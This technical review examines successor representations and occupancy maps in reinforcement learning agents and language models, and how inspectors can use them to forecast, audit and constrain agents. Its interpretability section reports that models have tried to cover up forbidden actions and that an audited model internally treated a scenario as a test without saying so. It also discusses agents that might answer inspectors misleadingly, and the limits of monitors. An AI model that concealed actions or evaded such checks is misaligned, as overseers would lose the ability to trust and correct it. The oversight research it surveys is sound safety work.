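Arditi's blending step multiplies the word vectors by I + T. The SR is I + γT + γ²T² + …, so one round of blending gives its first two terms, apart from the discount. Further rounds in later layers would add higher powers of T. Since Tᵏ gives the probability of each word appearing k places later, a network that averages over nearby words, with less weight on distant ones, will produce something close to the SR without learning to predict occupancy.

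Plots of the strongest components can't distinguish I + T from M. T, I + T and M have the same eigenvectors. If one step of the walk multiplies an eigenvector by λ, then I + T multiplies it by 1 + λ and M multiplies it by 1/(1 − γλ). Both factors increase with λ, so the two maps have the same strongest components on a ring or on the community graph. Park and colleagues prove that activations also have these main components if they minimise the Dirichlet energy without collapsing to a single point.

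Their ring experiment is another reason for caution. Its prompts listed random pairs of neighbours instead of a continuous walk, so words further apart in the text carried no direct information about longer routes. The ring still appeared in the activations, as expected if blending adjacent words is enough to create it.

None of these prompts can show planning, because the model has no destination, reward or choice of route. Knowing each word's neighbours is enough for it to predict as well as possible. Because every step in the text is random, the prompts also don't test whether the model would average over later choices or pick the best of them.

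### Can language models act on these maps?

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on walks through grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. When the walk formed the start of their own reply, the models reliably continued it with a valid next word. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to answer in a separate reply, although their activations reflected the grid or line at least as well as in the first case.

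A harder task required the model to use the grid's layout. After the walk, the prompt gave up to ten examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two places below it, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. The best scores were about 40%, on the four-by-four grid, where guessing any neighbour seen in the walk would score 33% for a rule that moves only one place. When the prompt included each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75% on that grid, so they could often learn the rule. The activations also reflected the grid less faithfully when the same words appeared in the examples, and Lepori and colleagues call the maps largely "inert".

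This doesn't rule out an occupancy map. M records how soon and how often a random walk reaches each word, but not which words are "below" others, so even a model with a perfect M would have to combine several rows to recover directions. The results do show that having a map in the activations doesn't mean the model can use it.

Lepori and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out their reasoning before answering. Some of these models did fairly well on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Two Gemini models scored almost perfectly when the prompt described the grid. Much stronger models released since then may do better. But a model that solves the task by listing the links in its written reasoning and searching through them would be using a one-step model, not an occupancy map.

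Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, found evidence that language models combine separate facts even without being told to reason in writing. They gave 11 open models pairs of facts, such as "Alice has a daughter called Beth" and "Beth has a daughter called Carol", and asked about relationships that followed from them. The larger models could answer even when the names were random strings of letters.

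The researchers then replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those at "Eve" from a text about another family. The model answered as though Eve had taken Beth's place, with Alice as her mother and Carol as her daughter. If the activations at "Eve" had recorded who Eve's mother was, the model should have named the mother from the other text. The model therefore seems to keep the structure of the family separate from the names. From further experiments, Qin and colleagues conclude that models store relationships mainly as pairwise links and combine them when a question requires it, rather than placing everyone on one map in advance. An occupancy map would combine more of the links beforehand. But their texts stated the facts directly, in chains of only two links, so a model that reads a long walk might behave differently.

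### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Agents trained to play games offer better evidence about planning, because they have goals and choose their own actions. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network called DRC that plays the game well, although its designers gave it no world model. Each of its three layers runs three times before every move.

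Bush and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's activations, to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The probes did far better than similar classifiers given only the board, so the network had worked out much of this information itself. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before acting, the predictions improved with each additional run of the network's layers. The agent seemed to extend routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and it dropped routes that turned out to be blocked.

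They then altered these plans. In 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, they added the probe's vectors to the activations to mark the short route as unused and point the agent toward the long one. When they did this in the final layer, the agent solved the level by the long route 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random vectors of similar size. In 200 levels with two routes for a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

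The plan resembles a row of an occupancy table in that it predicts which squares the agent and boxes will visit from the current position. But it describes the agent's intended behaviour rather than a random walk. The walls and targets also change between levels, so the network has to produce a new plan for each one and can't be reading it from a stored table.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how a similar network builds its plan. The network has path channels, which are sets of units, one per square, that become active where a box or the agent will move in a particular direction. The weights between these units extend a path one square at a time in the direction of the move. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a path and removes its last few squares so that another route can take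 over. The paper describes the weights as part of a learned transition model. The network therefore learned something like a one-step model and a search procedure without being designed to.

Erasing what 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%, and to 37 randomly chosen path channels by 41.3%. The researchers also used their account of the agent to improve it. After they made the path-extending weights 1.4 times as strong, the agent, which had trained on ten-by-ten boards, solved a forty-by-forty level.

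The evidence for planning is much more direct here than in the language-model studies, but the game may favour this solution. Moves in Sokoban affect only nearby squares, and DRC's units are laid out in a grid that matches the board. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in another type of network and another game, but they say it is still unknown whether agents in general learn to plan.

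### Can MuZero's model judge unfamiliar policies?

MuZero (2020), a DeepMind system for board games and Atari, learns a model and searches with it before each move. The model predicts rewards, values and likely actions after a given sequence of moves, rather than the next board or screen. In principle, a planner can judge any policy with such a model, but not with an SR.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested MuZero's learned model in two control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and in the Atari game Breakout. The model's predictions were very accurate for the next few steps of the agent's usual behaviour, but the errors grew with each further step and were larger for action sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training gave very inaccurate evaluations of the better policies that the same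 agents learned later. It would therefore have been hard to find those policies by searching with an early model.

MuZero normally steers its search toward actions that its policy network favours. He et al. instead gave every action equal preference, and estimated values at the end of each search by random play inside the model rather than with MuZero's value network. This search can work well with the true rules of the environment, but with the learned model it did much worse in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When they restored the policy network's guidance, searching with the learned model improved on the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than searching with the true rules did. The guidance helps partly because it keeps the search among actions for which the model is more accurate.

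Complete MuZero agents played considerably better with search than without it. But MuZero's model, like an SR, depends on the behaviour that produced its training data, even though it accepts any sequence of actions. So finding a one-step model inside an agent would not show that the agent could plan well along routes it rarely takes.

### How the training objective changes what an agent represents

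The training method also affects which features of an environment a network represents. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two networks, identical except for their output layers, to find a goal in a labyrinth with six left-or-right choices. Both networks solved the task, one trained with DQN, which predicts action values, and the other with PPO, which adjusts the policy directly.

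DQN gave similar activations to states that play the same role in the maze, such as matching positions in two mirror-image branches away from the goal. PPO gave similar activations to states with the same best action. Only 5% of the pairs of states that shared a best action also played the same role, so overlap between the groups doesn't explain these results. DQN learns from stored experience and PPO from its current policy, so Halvagal and colleagues also tested SARSA, which predicts values like DQN but learns from its current policy like PPO. SARSA resembled DQN, which suggests that the objective, rather than the source of the experience, explains the difference.

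Neither pattern looks much like an SR. Two dead ends in mirror-image branches have the same value, but their rows in M differ because each predicts visits mainly to its own branch. A network that represents them similarly has lost some of the location information in M. The researchers did not test agents trained on successor representations or with an explicit model, and similar activations don't rule out a map in some smaller part of a network.

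They also described the labyrinth to Qwen2.5-72B, an open language model, and examined its activations. States with the same best action were similar whether the prompt showed the maze as a drawn tree or as a list of links. States with the same role were more similar than other states at the same depth only when the prompt showed the tree. A map found in a language model with one kind of prompt may therefore not appear with another, even when both describe the same environment.

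### Which explanation fits best?

A one-step model with search is clearly the best explanation for the Sokoban agents. For DQN and PPO in the labyrinth, values and preferred actions explain the results without any map. Using the random-walk formula in training, as ROVER does, doesn't show that the trained network stores random-walk occupancies.

Language models are harder to classify. The SR-like signals from random walks may well come from copying and blending neighbouring words, and the experiments with families point toward separate links. But the other experiments by Demircan and colleagues suggest that a language model can learn values from a prompt. Llama 3 70B played a game with two choices per round, where only the second earned points. Q-learning described its choices better than a version that ignored future rewards. One feature correlated at 0.58 with the TD error for reward, and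 switching it off made the model play worse. Switching off a feature unrelated to the TD error did not make the model's choices less like Q-learning. The same network may therefore use values in a game with rewards and links between words in a text without rewards.

An experiment based on the two-step tree could distinguish between these explanations. A language model would read many random walks down the tree, with arbitrary words for the places and no rewards. The experimenter would then state the rewards and ask for only the first move, without written reasoning. As before, the left junction leads to rewards of 1 and 0, and the right end has a reward of 0.75. In a second test, the experimenter would lower the reward on the right to 0.4 and say that the path from the left junction to the reward of 1 is closed.

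| What the model uses | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Stored random-walk occupancies | Right (0.75 against 0.5) | Left (0.5 against 0.4) |
| One-step model with search | Left (1 against 0.75) | Right (0.4 against 0) |
| Values learned only from earlier rewards | No consistent choice | No consistent choice |

The model with stored occupancies would choose wrongly both times, in opposite directions, so a general preference for one side couldn't explain the result. A default representation with a small λ would go left both times, because it nearly maximises over later choices but its table would be out of date. Going right both times would be ambiguous, because heavy discounting could produce that result with either a random-walk map or a search. The experimenter would also have to vary the words and swap the sides to cancel any preferences the model already had.

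The experimenter could then leave the text unchanged and alter only the activations that represent the link from the junction to the 1, much as Qin and colleagues exchanged names. If the model searches through links, this should change its choice at both the start and the junction. If it keeps a separate row of occupancies for each place, its choice at the start should stay the same until the experimenter also alters the row for the start.

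## What can an inspector learn from an agent's occupancy map?

Designers can build an occupancy map into an agent, as they do with FB, but no experiment has yet shown that a language model uses one to choose its actions. An inspector who can read an agent's map can forecast where the agent will spend its time. Working out how the environment behaves or what the agent is trying to achieve is harder and usually requires information beyond the map.

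### Recovering the one-step transitions

The best case is an exact table with a row for every state. The inspector can then use the formula from earlier to recover the transition matrix:

T = (I − M⁻¹)/γ.

For the random walk in the three-cell corridor with γ = 0.5, the calculation goes as follows, with each row listing the left end, the middle and the right end:

| Starting cell | M | M⁻¹ | T |
|---|---|---|---|
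| Left | 1.167, 0.667, 0.167 | 1, −0.5, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Middle | 0.333, 1.333, 0.333 | −0.25, 1, −0.25 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 |
| Right | 0.167, 0.667, 1.167 | 0, −0.5, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |

The last column is the corridor's floor plan. The inspector doesn't need to know γ in advance, because every row of M sums to 1/(1 − γ). Here that sum is 2, so γ is 1/2.

The calculation is much more sensitive to errors when γ is close to 1. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the table is exact except that the middle's occupancy of the right end, which should be 24.87, is 1% too high. The recovered probability of going right from the middle is then 0.83 instead of 0.5, and the probability of staying in the middle is −0.33. At γ = 0.5, the same 1% error would change the probability of going right only to 0.507. When γ is close to 1, the rows of neighbouring states are nearly the same, and the inverse depends on the small differences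 between them. The inspector can at least tell from a negative probability that something in the table is wrong.

### What the agent can do and what it tends to do

Even an exact T mixes the environment's behaviour with the agent's. Suppose T gives an agent in the middle of the corridor a 0.9 chance of going right. The floor may be level and the agent may prefer the right, or the floor may slope so steeply that the agent ends up on the right nine times out of ten, whichever way it turns. T and M are the same in both cases. But if somebody put a reward on the left, only the agent on the level floor could start going left.

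A larger table can separate these cases. It needs a row for each pair of state and action, and a column for each pair too, so that it records what the agent does on each visit. Applying the same formula to this table gives

P(s′ | s, a) π(a′ | s′),

which is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′ and that the agent then takes action a′. Adding this up over a′ leaves P(s′ | s, a), the environment's response to the action. Dividing by that response gives the policy. On the level floor, the inspector would find that turning left from the middle always leads to the left end, and on the slope that it does so one time in ten.

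The larger table takes as much space as SR-Dyna's, and it needs data on every action. If the agent never turned left during training, the inspector can't learn from the table whether the floor slopes.

### What one row hides

An inspector may be tempted to read only the row for the agent's present state, since this row is the forecast of what happens next. Consider two agents that leave a starting state for x or y. One picks x or y at random and stays there. The other picks afresh at every step. With γ = 0.5, their tables are:

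| Agent | From | Start | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks once | Start | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| | x | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| | y | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Picks at every step | Start | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| | x | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| | y | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The starting rows are identical, so the two agents have the same value at the start for any rewards attached to the states. But the agents pose different risks if x and y are hospital wards and a robot could carry an infection from one to the other. The agent that picks once never visits both wards, while the other has a 7/8 probability of visiting both within four steps.

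The difference is visible in the rows for x and y in this example, but even the full table can fail if the agent has memory. Suppose an agent in the corridor picks an end at random at the start of each run, then shuttles between that end and the middle. Over many runs, it leaves the middle toward each end equally often. One-step TD learning uses only these single moves, so it arrives at the random-walk table, just as it averaged over the open and locked doors in the pooled recordings. In that table, the occupancy of the left end starting from the right end is 0.167, though no run that visits the right end also visits the left. To avoid this error, the designer would have to include the agent's remembered choice in the state.

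### Compressed maps

Large environments need compressed maps, and these lose more. Earlier, dropping the weakest of the corridor's three patterns left a reward in the middle impossible to locate. The same compression also spoils the recovery of T. The compressed table is:

| From | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 1 |

This table has no inverse, because the middle row is the average of the other two. An inspector could also easily misread the zeros as meaning that there is no route between the ends, when the agent can get from one to the other in two moves. The inspector could instead convert each remaining pattern's factor, 1/(1 − γλ), back into λ and use those values to rebuild a transition matrix. This gives the same next-step probabilities from every cell, 0.25 for each end and 0.5 for the middle. These are correct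 as long-run averages, but they don't show which cells are connected.

With an FB model, the inspector can multiply F(s, a, z) by B(s′) to estimate the occupancy of any state s′, but they have to think of the state first. The numbers inside F and B have no labels, so an inspector who never asks about the store room won't find out that the agent is heading there.

### Explanations from expected visits

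*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) was an early proposal to use such maps for inspection. Most methods for explaining a trained agent at the time identified what in the agent's current surroundings had prompted an action. Yau and colleagues wanted to know what the agent predicted the action would lead to.

Researchers have argued that nobody can work out afterwards, from an agent's values alone, which way it planned to go. In their example, the agent first moves up or down and then makes a second choice. After either move, the better second choice earns 2 and the other earns 1. The value of the starting state is therefore 2 whether the agent plans to go up or down.

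Their remedy is to record the expected visits during training. Alongside its Q-values, the agent learns a "belief map" H, with an entry for every future state-action pair. The agent updates H by the TD rule for occupancy, assuming it will next take the action with the highest Q-value. This is the ordinary Q-value update with the reward replaced by a record of the visit. If both tables start at zero and rewards depend only on the state and action, then multiplying H by the rewards gives exactly the agent's Q-values after every update, even while H and Q may both be wrong about the world.

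The map can therefore expose an agent's mistakes. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of recorded hands. Its belief map showed that it stopped taking cards too early because it overestimated its chance of going over 21. Running the agent from the same hand would have shown the likely outcomes, but not what the agent had learned to expect. In a taxi game, they subtracted the maps for the best and second-best actions to show how the agent's expectations differed. In one case, the maps showed two equally good routes. In another, the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck where it was.

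The impossibility argument rules out only explanations that use the values alone. An inspector who can also run the agent will see whether it goes up or down. The guarantee for H covers only tables. For agents that use neural networks, Yau and colleagues trained a second network to predict H, and the random starting weights of the two networks are enough to break the proof. They warn that an inspector could then attribute the wrong intention to an agent. They also say the method suits small problems whose states are easy to display.

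H does not necessarily show what an agent intends. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a test for intention. An agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make that action as good for the agent as the one it chose. Take a robot surgeon that performs a risky operation to save a patient, who dies. Withholding surgery would not become as good as operating if it were also guaranteed to kill the patient, so the robot did not intend the death. An occupancy map could give the patient's death the same high number whether the robot was trying to save the patient or kill them.

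Multiplying each state's occupancy by its reward would help a little, because it would show which states contribute to the action's value. But under the same definition, an agent also intends the steps that are useful for reaching its goal, and many of these have no reward of their own. A robot that fetches a key to open a door intends to get the key, even though occupancy times reward is zero for the state where it gets the key.

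### Forecasting the next five moves

An overseer who mainly wants warning of what an agent is about to do can use sources other than the occupancy map. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared some of them using four agents trained to play Sokoban. MuZero and Thinker plan with a learned world model. DRC and IMPALA are built without one, though researchers later found plans for the player and the boxes in DRC's network. IMPALA shows no sign of planning. For each agent, they trained a separate network to predict the next five actions, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right. They also trained the same kind of network to predict whether the agent would step on a randomly chosen blue square within five moves. The square had no effect on the game.

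The network predicted MuZero's next five actions 40% of the time when given only the current position and the action the agent had just chosen. Adding the line of play MuZero had searched most often raised this to 87%, after training on 50,000 moves. The activations of DRC and IMPALA moderately improved predictions of their actions. They didn't help with the blue square, probably because an agent has no reason to keep track of something that never affects its reward. This is a problem for any overseer who cares about things the reward leaves out.

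Chung and colleagues also tried simulation for DRC and IMPALA. They trained a world model separately, ran the agent inside it for five steps, and gave the result to the predicting network. This gave better predictions of both actions and the blue square than reading the plans of MuZero and Thinker, because the world model was nearly perfect.

They then made accurate modelling harder in three ways, by shrinking the world model, cancelling a quarter of the agent's moves at random, and showing the player up to one step from its true position. Action forecasts based on simulation generally suffered more than those based on internal plans. A planner can often choose sensibly with a rough model, but an agent running in a bad simulation ends up in strange positions, where it may behave strangely. The results for the blue square were mixed.

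The researchers read plans from two agents and simulated the other two, so some of the difference may come from the agents. The comparison also used only one game, and none of the four agents had an occupancy map. A row of M would suit the question about the blue square better than the question about five actions, because it adds up visits over time and so loses their order.

### Extracting a transition model from choices

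An inspector who can't see inside the agent may still be able to recover its model of the environment. The proof by Richens and colleagues that capable agents contain world models includes a procedure for extracting one by offering the agent bets.

Suppose the inspector wants to know the probability P that action a in state s leads to s′. They give the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways:

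1. Begin with action a. Then go to s and take action a, ten times in all, and arrive in s′ at most k times.
2. Begin with some other action b. Then do the same, and arrive in s′ more than k times.

The agent can't influence how often the move succeeds, so its first action depends on which result it has learned to treat as more likely. The inspector repeats the question with larger and larger k until the agent switches from b to a. If P is 0.7, an optimal agent switches at k = 7, because the chance of at most six successes is 35% and the chance of at most seven is 62%. It would also switch at k = 7 for any other P between about 0.65 and 0.74, so a finer estimate requires more attempts. A less competent agent gives a less precise estimate. One that achieves only half the best possible success rate (δ = 0.5) might switch anywhere from k = 6 to k = 8.

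Unlike a recovered T, the result covers each action separately, so it would distinguish the sloping corridor from the level one. But it doesn't show which action the agent prefers when it isn't given a goal. M for the agent's usual policy would show that.

The proof assumes that the agent sees the full state, acts without randomness and accepts goals of this form. Later work relaxed the first two conditions. The environment must have finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. The agent must also be able to pursue long sequences of sub-goals. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing can be recovered from an agent that is competent only at goals for the next step. For instance, if all actions had the same effects, any choice would be optimal for such an agent, whatever the transition probabilities.

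Rare transitions are the hardest to recover, and they may be the ones an overseer worries about most. With an optimal agent and sequences of 51 sub-goals, the error bound for a transition with P = 0.01 is 0.02, so the estimate could be zero. Reducing the bound to 0.001 would take sequences of nearly 20,000 sub-goals.

The researchers tested a simpler version of the procedure, which used only the agents' choices, in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 random moves to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption. Whether 0.034 is a small error depends on which transitions were averaged. The mean probability is at least 0.2 across an action's possible outcomes, since each action had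 at most five, but only 0.05 across all 20 states.

Unlike methods that look for a model inside the network, this procedure uses only the agent's choices, so it works when the weights are secret. It gives the same answer for an agent that searches through links as for one that has compiled its knowledge into another form. However, it may miss knowledge that the agent has but uses badly, which a probe of the activations might find.

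If an inspector assumes that the agent is competent in the real environment, they can interpret the extracted model as a description of that environment. Richens and colleagues show that if the agent is instead competent by the standards of its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, including its mistakes. An inspector looking for an agent's false beliefs would want this second interpretation, and would also need some reason to think that the agent was not choosing its answers to mislead them.

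### What current tools can read from language models

Nobody can yet extract anything as complete as a transition matrix from a large language model's activations. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks in full and now favours work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

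One reason for the change is that overseers may soon learn less from a model's written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Another reason is that models have misbehaved, for example by trying to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time.

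Some newer tools translate activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. If the second copy succeeds, the description must carry much of the information in the activation. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods.

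A different tool, the J++ lens, reads out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report a preliminary finding that it recovers the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions, mostly because it discards groups of activations that give poor readings.

An inspector might learn from these tools that a model has a certain plan or expects a certain outcome, but not how probable that outcome is or what else the model expects. Reconstructing even one row of M would require both. Lindsey says that Anthropic already builds monitors on text translations of activations but does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, likewise describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring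 techniques as poorly understood.

### Checking a map against behaviour

An inspector can run some checks on an occupancy map using only the table. No entry should be negative, every diagonal entry should be at least 1, and in a task that never ends, all rows should have the same sum. But an outdated map can pass all of these checks, so the inspector also has to run the agent.

In the corridor, a few runs are enough to catch a large error. If the table gives the random-walk figure of 0.333 for the left end but the agent prefers the right, the true figure is 0.067, and the average over 25 runs from the middle will typically be within about 0.03 of that. The runs have to be long, however, because with γ = 0.99 the first 100 steps account for only 63% of a row's total. Detecting rare visits also takes many runs. If the agent enters a room in one run out of 1,000, the inspector needs about 3,000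 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Keeping each run as a full sequence, instead of just adding up the visits, would let the inspector spot the robot that moves between wards and the agent that shuttles to one end.

Accurate forecasts don't show that the agent uses the map. The blackjack player chooses its actions using only its Q-values, so H could be perfectly accurate without affecting its play. Revaluation tests can help if using the map would lead to a different choice than other explanations predict, as in the two-step tree.

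If the inspector can edit the map, a more direct test is to change one entry and see whether the agent's choice changes accordingly. Suppose the corridor has rewards of 1 at the left end and 1.2 at the right, and the agent in the middle compares its neighbours' values using the random-walk table. The left end's value is 1.367 and the right end's is 1.567, so the agent goes right. Reducing the right end's occupancy of itself from 1.167 to 0.9 lowers the right end's value to 1.247, and the agent should now go left. As a control, the inspector can instead reduce the right end's occupancy of the middle by the same amount. The middle has no reward, so the agent should still go right. The inspector has to switch off learning during the test, or the agent will gradually repair the entry. If the agent still goes right after the first edit, it is choosing by something other than this table.

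## Can occupancy predictions limit what an agent does?

An overseer who can predict where an agent will go may also want to limit where it goes, for example by requiring that a warehouse robot almost never enter the loading bay. Occupancy suits such rules because each rule involves only a few entries of M. But M describes one policy, and an agent that uses M to choose better actions stops following that policy.

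### Expected visits, costs and chances

The expected number of discounted visits to a hazard h, starting from s, is the single entry M(s, h). If some states are worse than others, the designer can give each a cost c(s′) per visit. The expected cost is then

K(s) = Σ M(s, s′) c(s′),

which is the formula for value with costs in place of rewards. When a new hazard appears, the designer changes c and keeps M. A typical rule requires K(s) to stay at or below a budget b.

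Expected visits differ from the probability of an accident. A robot that enters the loading bay once in every run has about the same occupancy there as one that enters it ten times in a tenth of its runs. To get a probability, let τ be the number of steps before the agent first arrives at h. It makes no visits before then, and from that moment on it expects M(h, h) of them. M(s, h) is therefore the average of γ^τ multiplied by M(h, h), so

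average of γ^τ = M(s, h) / M(h, h),

where runs that never reach h count as zero. For a random walk in the three-cell corridor with γ = 0.5, the figure from the left end to the right end is 0.167/1.167, or 0.143. This is the chance that the agent gets there if the run has a probability of 1 − γ of ending before each step. Without such interruptions, the random walk is certain to get there eventually.

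The discounted chance of reaching h also limits the chance of reaching it within n steps. Each run that reaches h in that time counts for at least γⁿ in the average, so the chance is at most the discounted chance divided by γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, a discounted chance of 0.01 means the agent has at most a 2.7% chance of reaching h within 100 steps. With γ = 0.9, the same discounted chance gives no useful limit for 100 steps, because reaching h that late hardly affects M.

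Errors in M lead to errors in these estimates. If costs lie between 0 and c_max, the error in K(s) can be as large as c_max times half the total absolute error in the row for s. The factor is half because all rows have the same sum, so overestimates and underestimates balance. Suppose a robot's map, with γ = 0.99, shows it staying in a safe area forever. If the robot really has a 1% chance at each step of slipping into a pit that it can't leave, it will spend on average 49.7 of its 100 discounted steps there, but the map predicts zero. A table can contain the same mistake if the robot never found the pit during training.

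The overseer could add a safety margin to each estimate, but to choose the margin they need to know how wrong the map might be. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls for learned world models that engineers can analyse formally, and cites work on measuring the error that a model's simplifications introduce.

### When the policy changes

Even with an exact map, an agent may exceed an occupancy limit when its policy changes. Suppose the right end of the corridor is hazardous but also has a reward, and the overseer allows an occupancy of at most 0.4 there, starting from the middle. The random walk's occupancy there is 0.333, which is within the limit. But an agent that chooses greedily by random-walk values always goes right, which raises the occupancy to 0.667. The overseer could recompute M for the greedy policy, but would have to do so again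 whenever the agent learned something that changed its choices.

Random-walk occupancy does set a limit on every other policy, though a weak one. With A actions in each state, the argument goes as follows:

1. The random walk picks any given sequence of t actions with probability 1/A^t, and no policy can pick it with a probability above 1. Any policy's chance of being in h at step t is therefore at most A^t times the random walk's.
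2. M(s, h) includes the random walk's chance of being in h at step t, multiplied by γ^t. That chance is therefore at most M(s, h)/γ^t.
3. Together, these limit any policy's chance of being in h at step t to (A/γ)^t × M(s, h).

For four actions, γ = 0.9 and t = 5, the factor is about 1,734. A random-walk entry of 0.001 therefore gives a limit of 1.7, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. More careful algebra wouldn't remove this weakness. If exactly one sequence of five moves leads to a hazard and the run ends there, the random-walk entry is 0.9⁵/4⁵, or about 0.0006, yet an agent that makes those five moves always reaches the hazard.

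The entry would have to be below 0.000006 to guarantee a chance of at most 1% at step 5. In a maze like this one, that means about one accident in 100,000 random runs, so a tester would need about 300,000 accident-free runs to be 95% confident that the rate is that low.

An exact zero is much more useful, because if M(s, h) is zero for a random walk that can take every action, no policy can get from s to h. But this holds only for an exact table and a fixed set of actions. A compressed map may show zero even though a route exists, and a robot that later learns to open doors may reach h through actions the random walk never tried.

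### Limits that hold for every policy

To limit all policies at once, the designer can drop the average over actions and check each action separately. Give every state a number U(s) that is never negative, with U(h) = 1, such that for every other state s and every action a

U(s) ≥ γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) U(s′).

The discounted value of U then can't rise on average from one step to the next, whatever the agent does, and it equals γ^τ if the agent reaches h at step τ. U(s) is therefore at least the discounted chance of reaching h from s under any policy.

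In the corridor, with the right end as the hazard, the random walk's discounted chances of reaching it are 0.143 from the left end, 0.286 from the middle and 1 from the right end. These values fail the test because the agent can go right from the middle, which requires U to be at least 0.5 there. The values 0.25, 0.5 and 1 pass, so no policy can have a discounted chance above 0.25 of getting from the left end to the right end. An agent that always goes right has exactly that chance.

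Such numbers serve as a certificate. They may be hard to find in a large system, but checking them takes only one step of lookahead from each state. Nora Ammann, who directs a research programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes a similar arrangement in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). AI systems would search for certificates, some of which could be neural networks, and a small, trusted program would check them.

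An FB model can estimate the worst case but cannot certify it. Setting z = B(h) gives the model's policy for reaching a hazard h, and F(s, a, z)·B(h) estimates how much time that policy would spend there. The estimate comes from trained networks and is least reliable for hazards that are rare in the data.

Another option is to use the fixed policy as a backup. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design that pairs an ambitious controller with a cautious backup. The overseer only has to show that the backup can still bring the system to safety after the ambitious controller's next moves, not that everything the ambitious controller does is safe. An SR suits this check because the backup's policy doesn't change. Before the agent takes action a in state s, the overseer looks up the backup's M(s, a, h), the expected visits to hazard h if the agent takes a and the backup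 then takes over.

If the overseer allows only actions for which this entry is exactly zero, and at least one such action is available at the start, the agent never reaches h. After any allowed action, the backup's own next move is also allowed, so the agent always has a safe choice. A small positive limit gives much weaker protection, because the agent can use the full limit again at every step. A 0.1% chance of an accident at each of 1,000 steps gives a 63% chance of at least one accident.

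### Learning to stay within a budget

A designer who knows the transition probabilities can compute the policy and its occupancy in a single calculation. Reward, cost and the rules that link visits to one state with visits to the next are linear in the state-action occupancies, so a standard linear programme finds the best policy within a cost budget. An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities has to learn the policy and its costs together.

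Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, use successor features for this. Their agent, SafeDSR, learns a second set of weights for cost alongside the usual ones for reward, so the same successor features ψ give both Q and the expected cost K. The agent usually takes the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − λK(s, a),

where λ is the price of a unit of cost. After each episode, the agent raises λ by 0.001 for every unit by which the episode's total cost exceeded the budget, or lowers it by the same rate if the cost was below budget, but never below zero.

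The test mazes for SafeDSR have one, two or three rooms. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 per step. Each step in a forbidden area adds a cost of 1, against a budget of 5. An episode ends after 1,000 steps if the agent hasn't reached the goal. The table compares SafeDSR with SafeDQN, which explores in the same way but learns a single value that already includes the penalty for costs, and with TRPO-PID, an established method. Each figure averages the middle half of ten training runs of 500,000 steps.

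| Rooms | Method | Episodes that reached the goal | Of these, within budget | Final reward | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | SafeDSR | 6,714 | 3,792 | 0.3 | 4.0 |
| One | SafeDQN | 15,966 | 8,164 | 0.7 | 5.2 |
| One | TRPO-PID | 7,514 | 6,899 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Two | SafeDSR | 3,491 | 2,138 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Two | SafeDQN | 1,213 | 98 | −4.9 | 3.2 |
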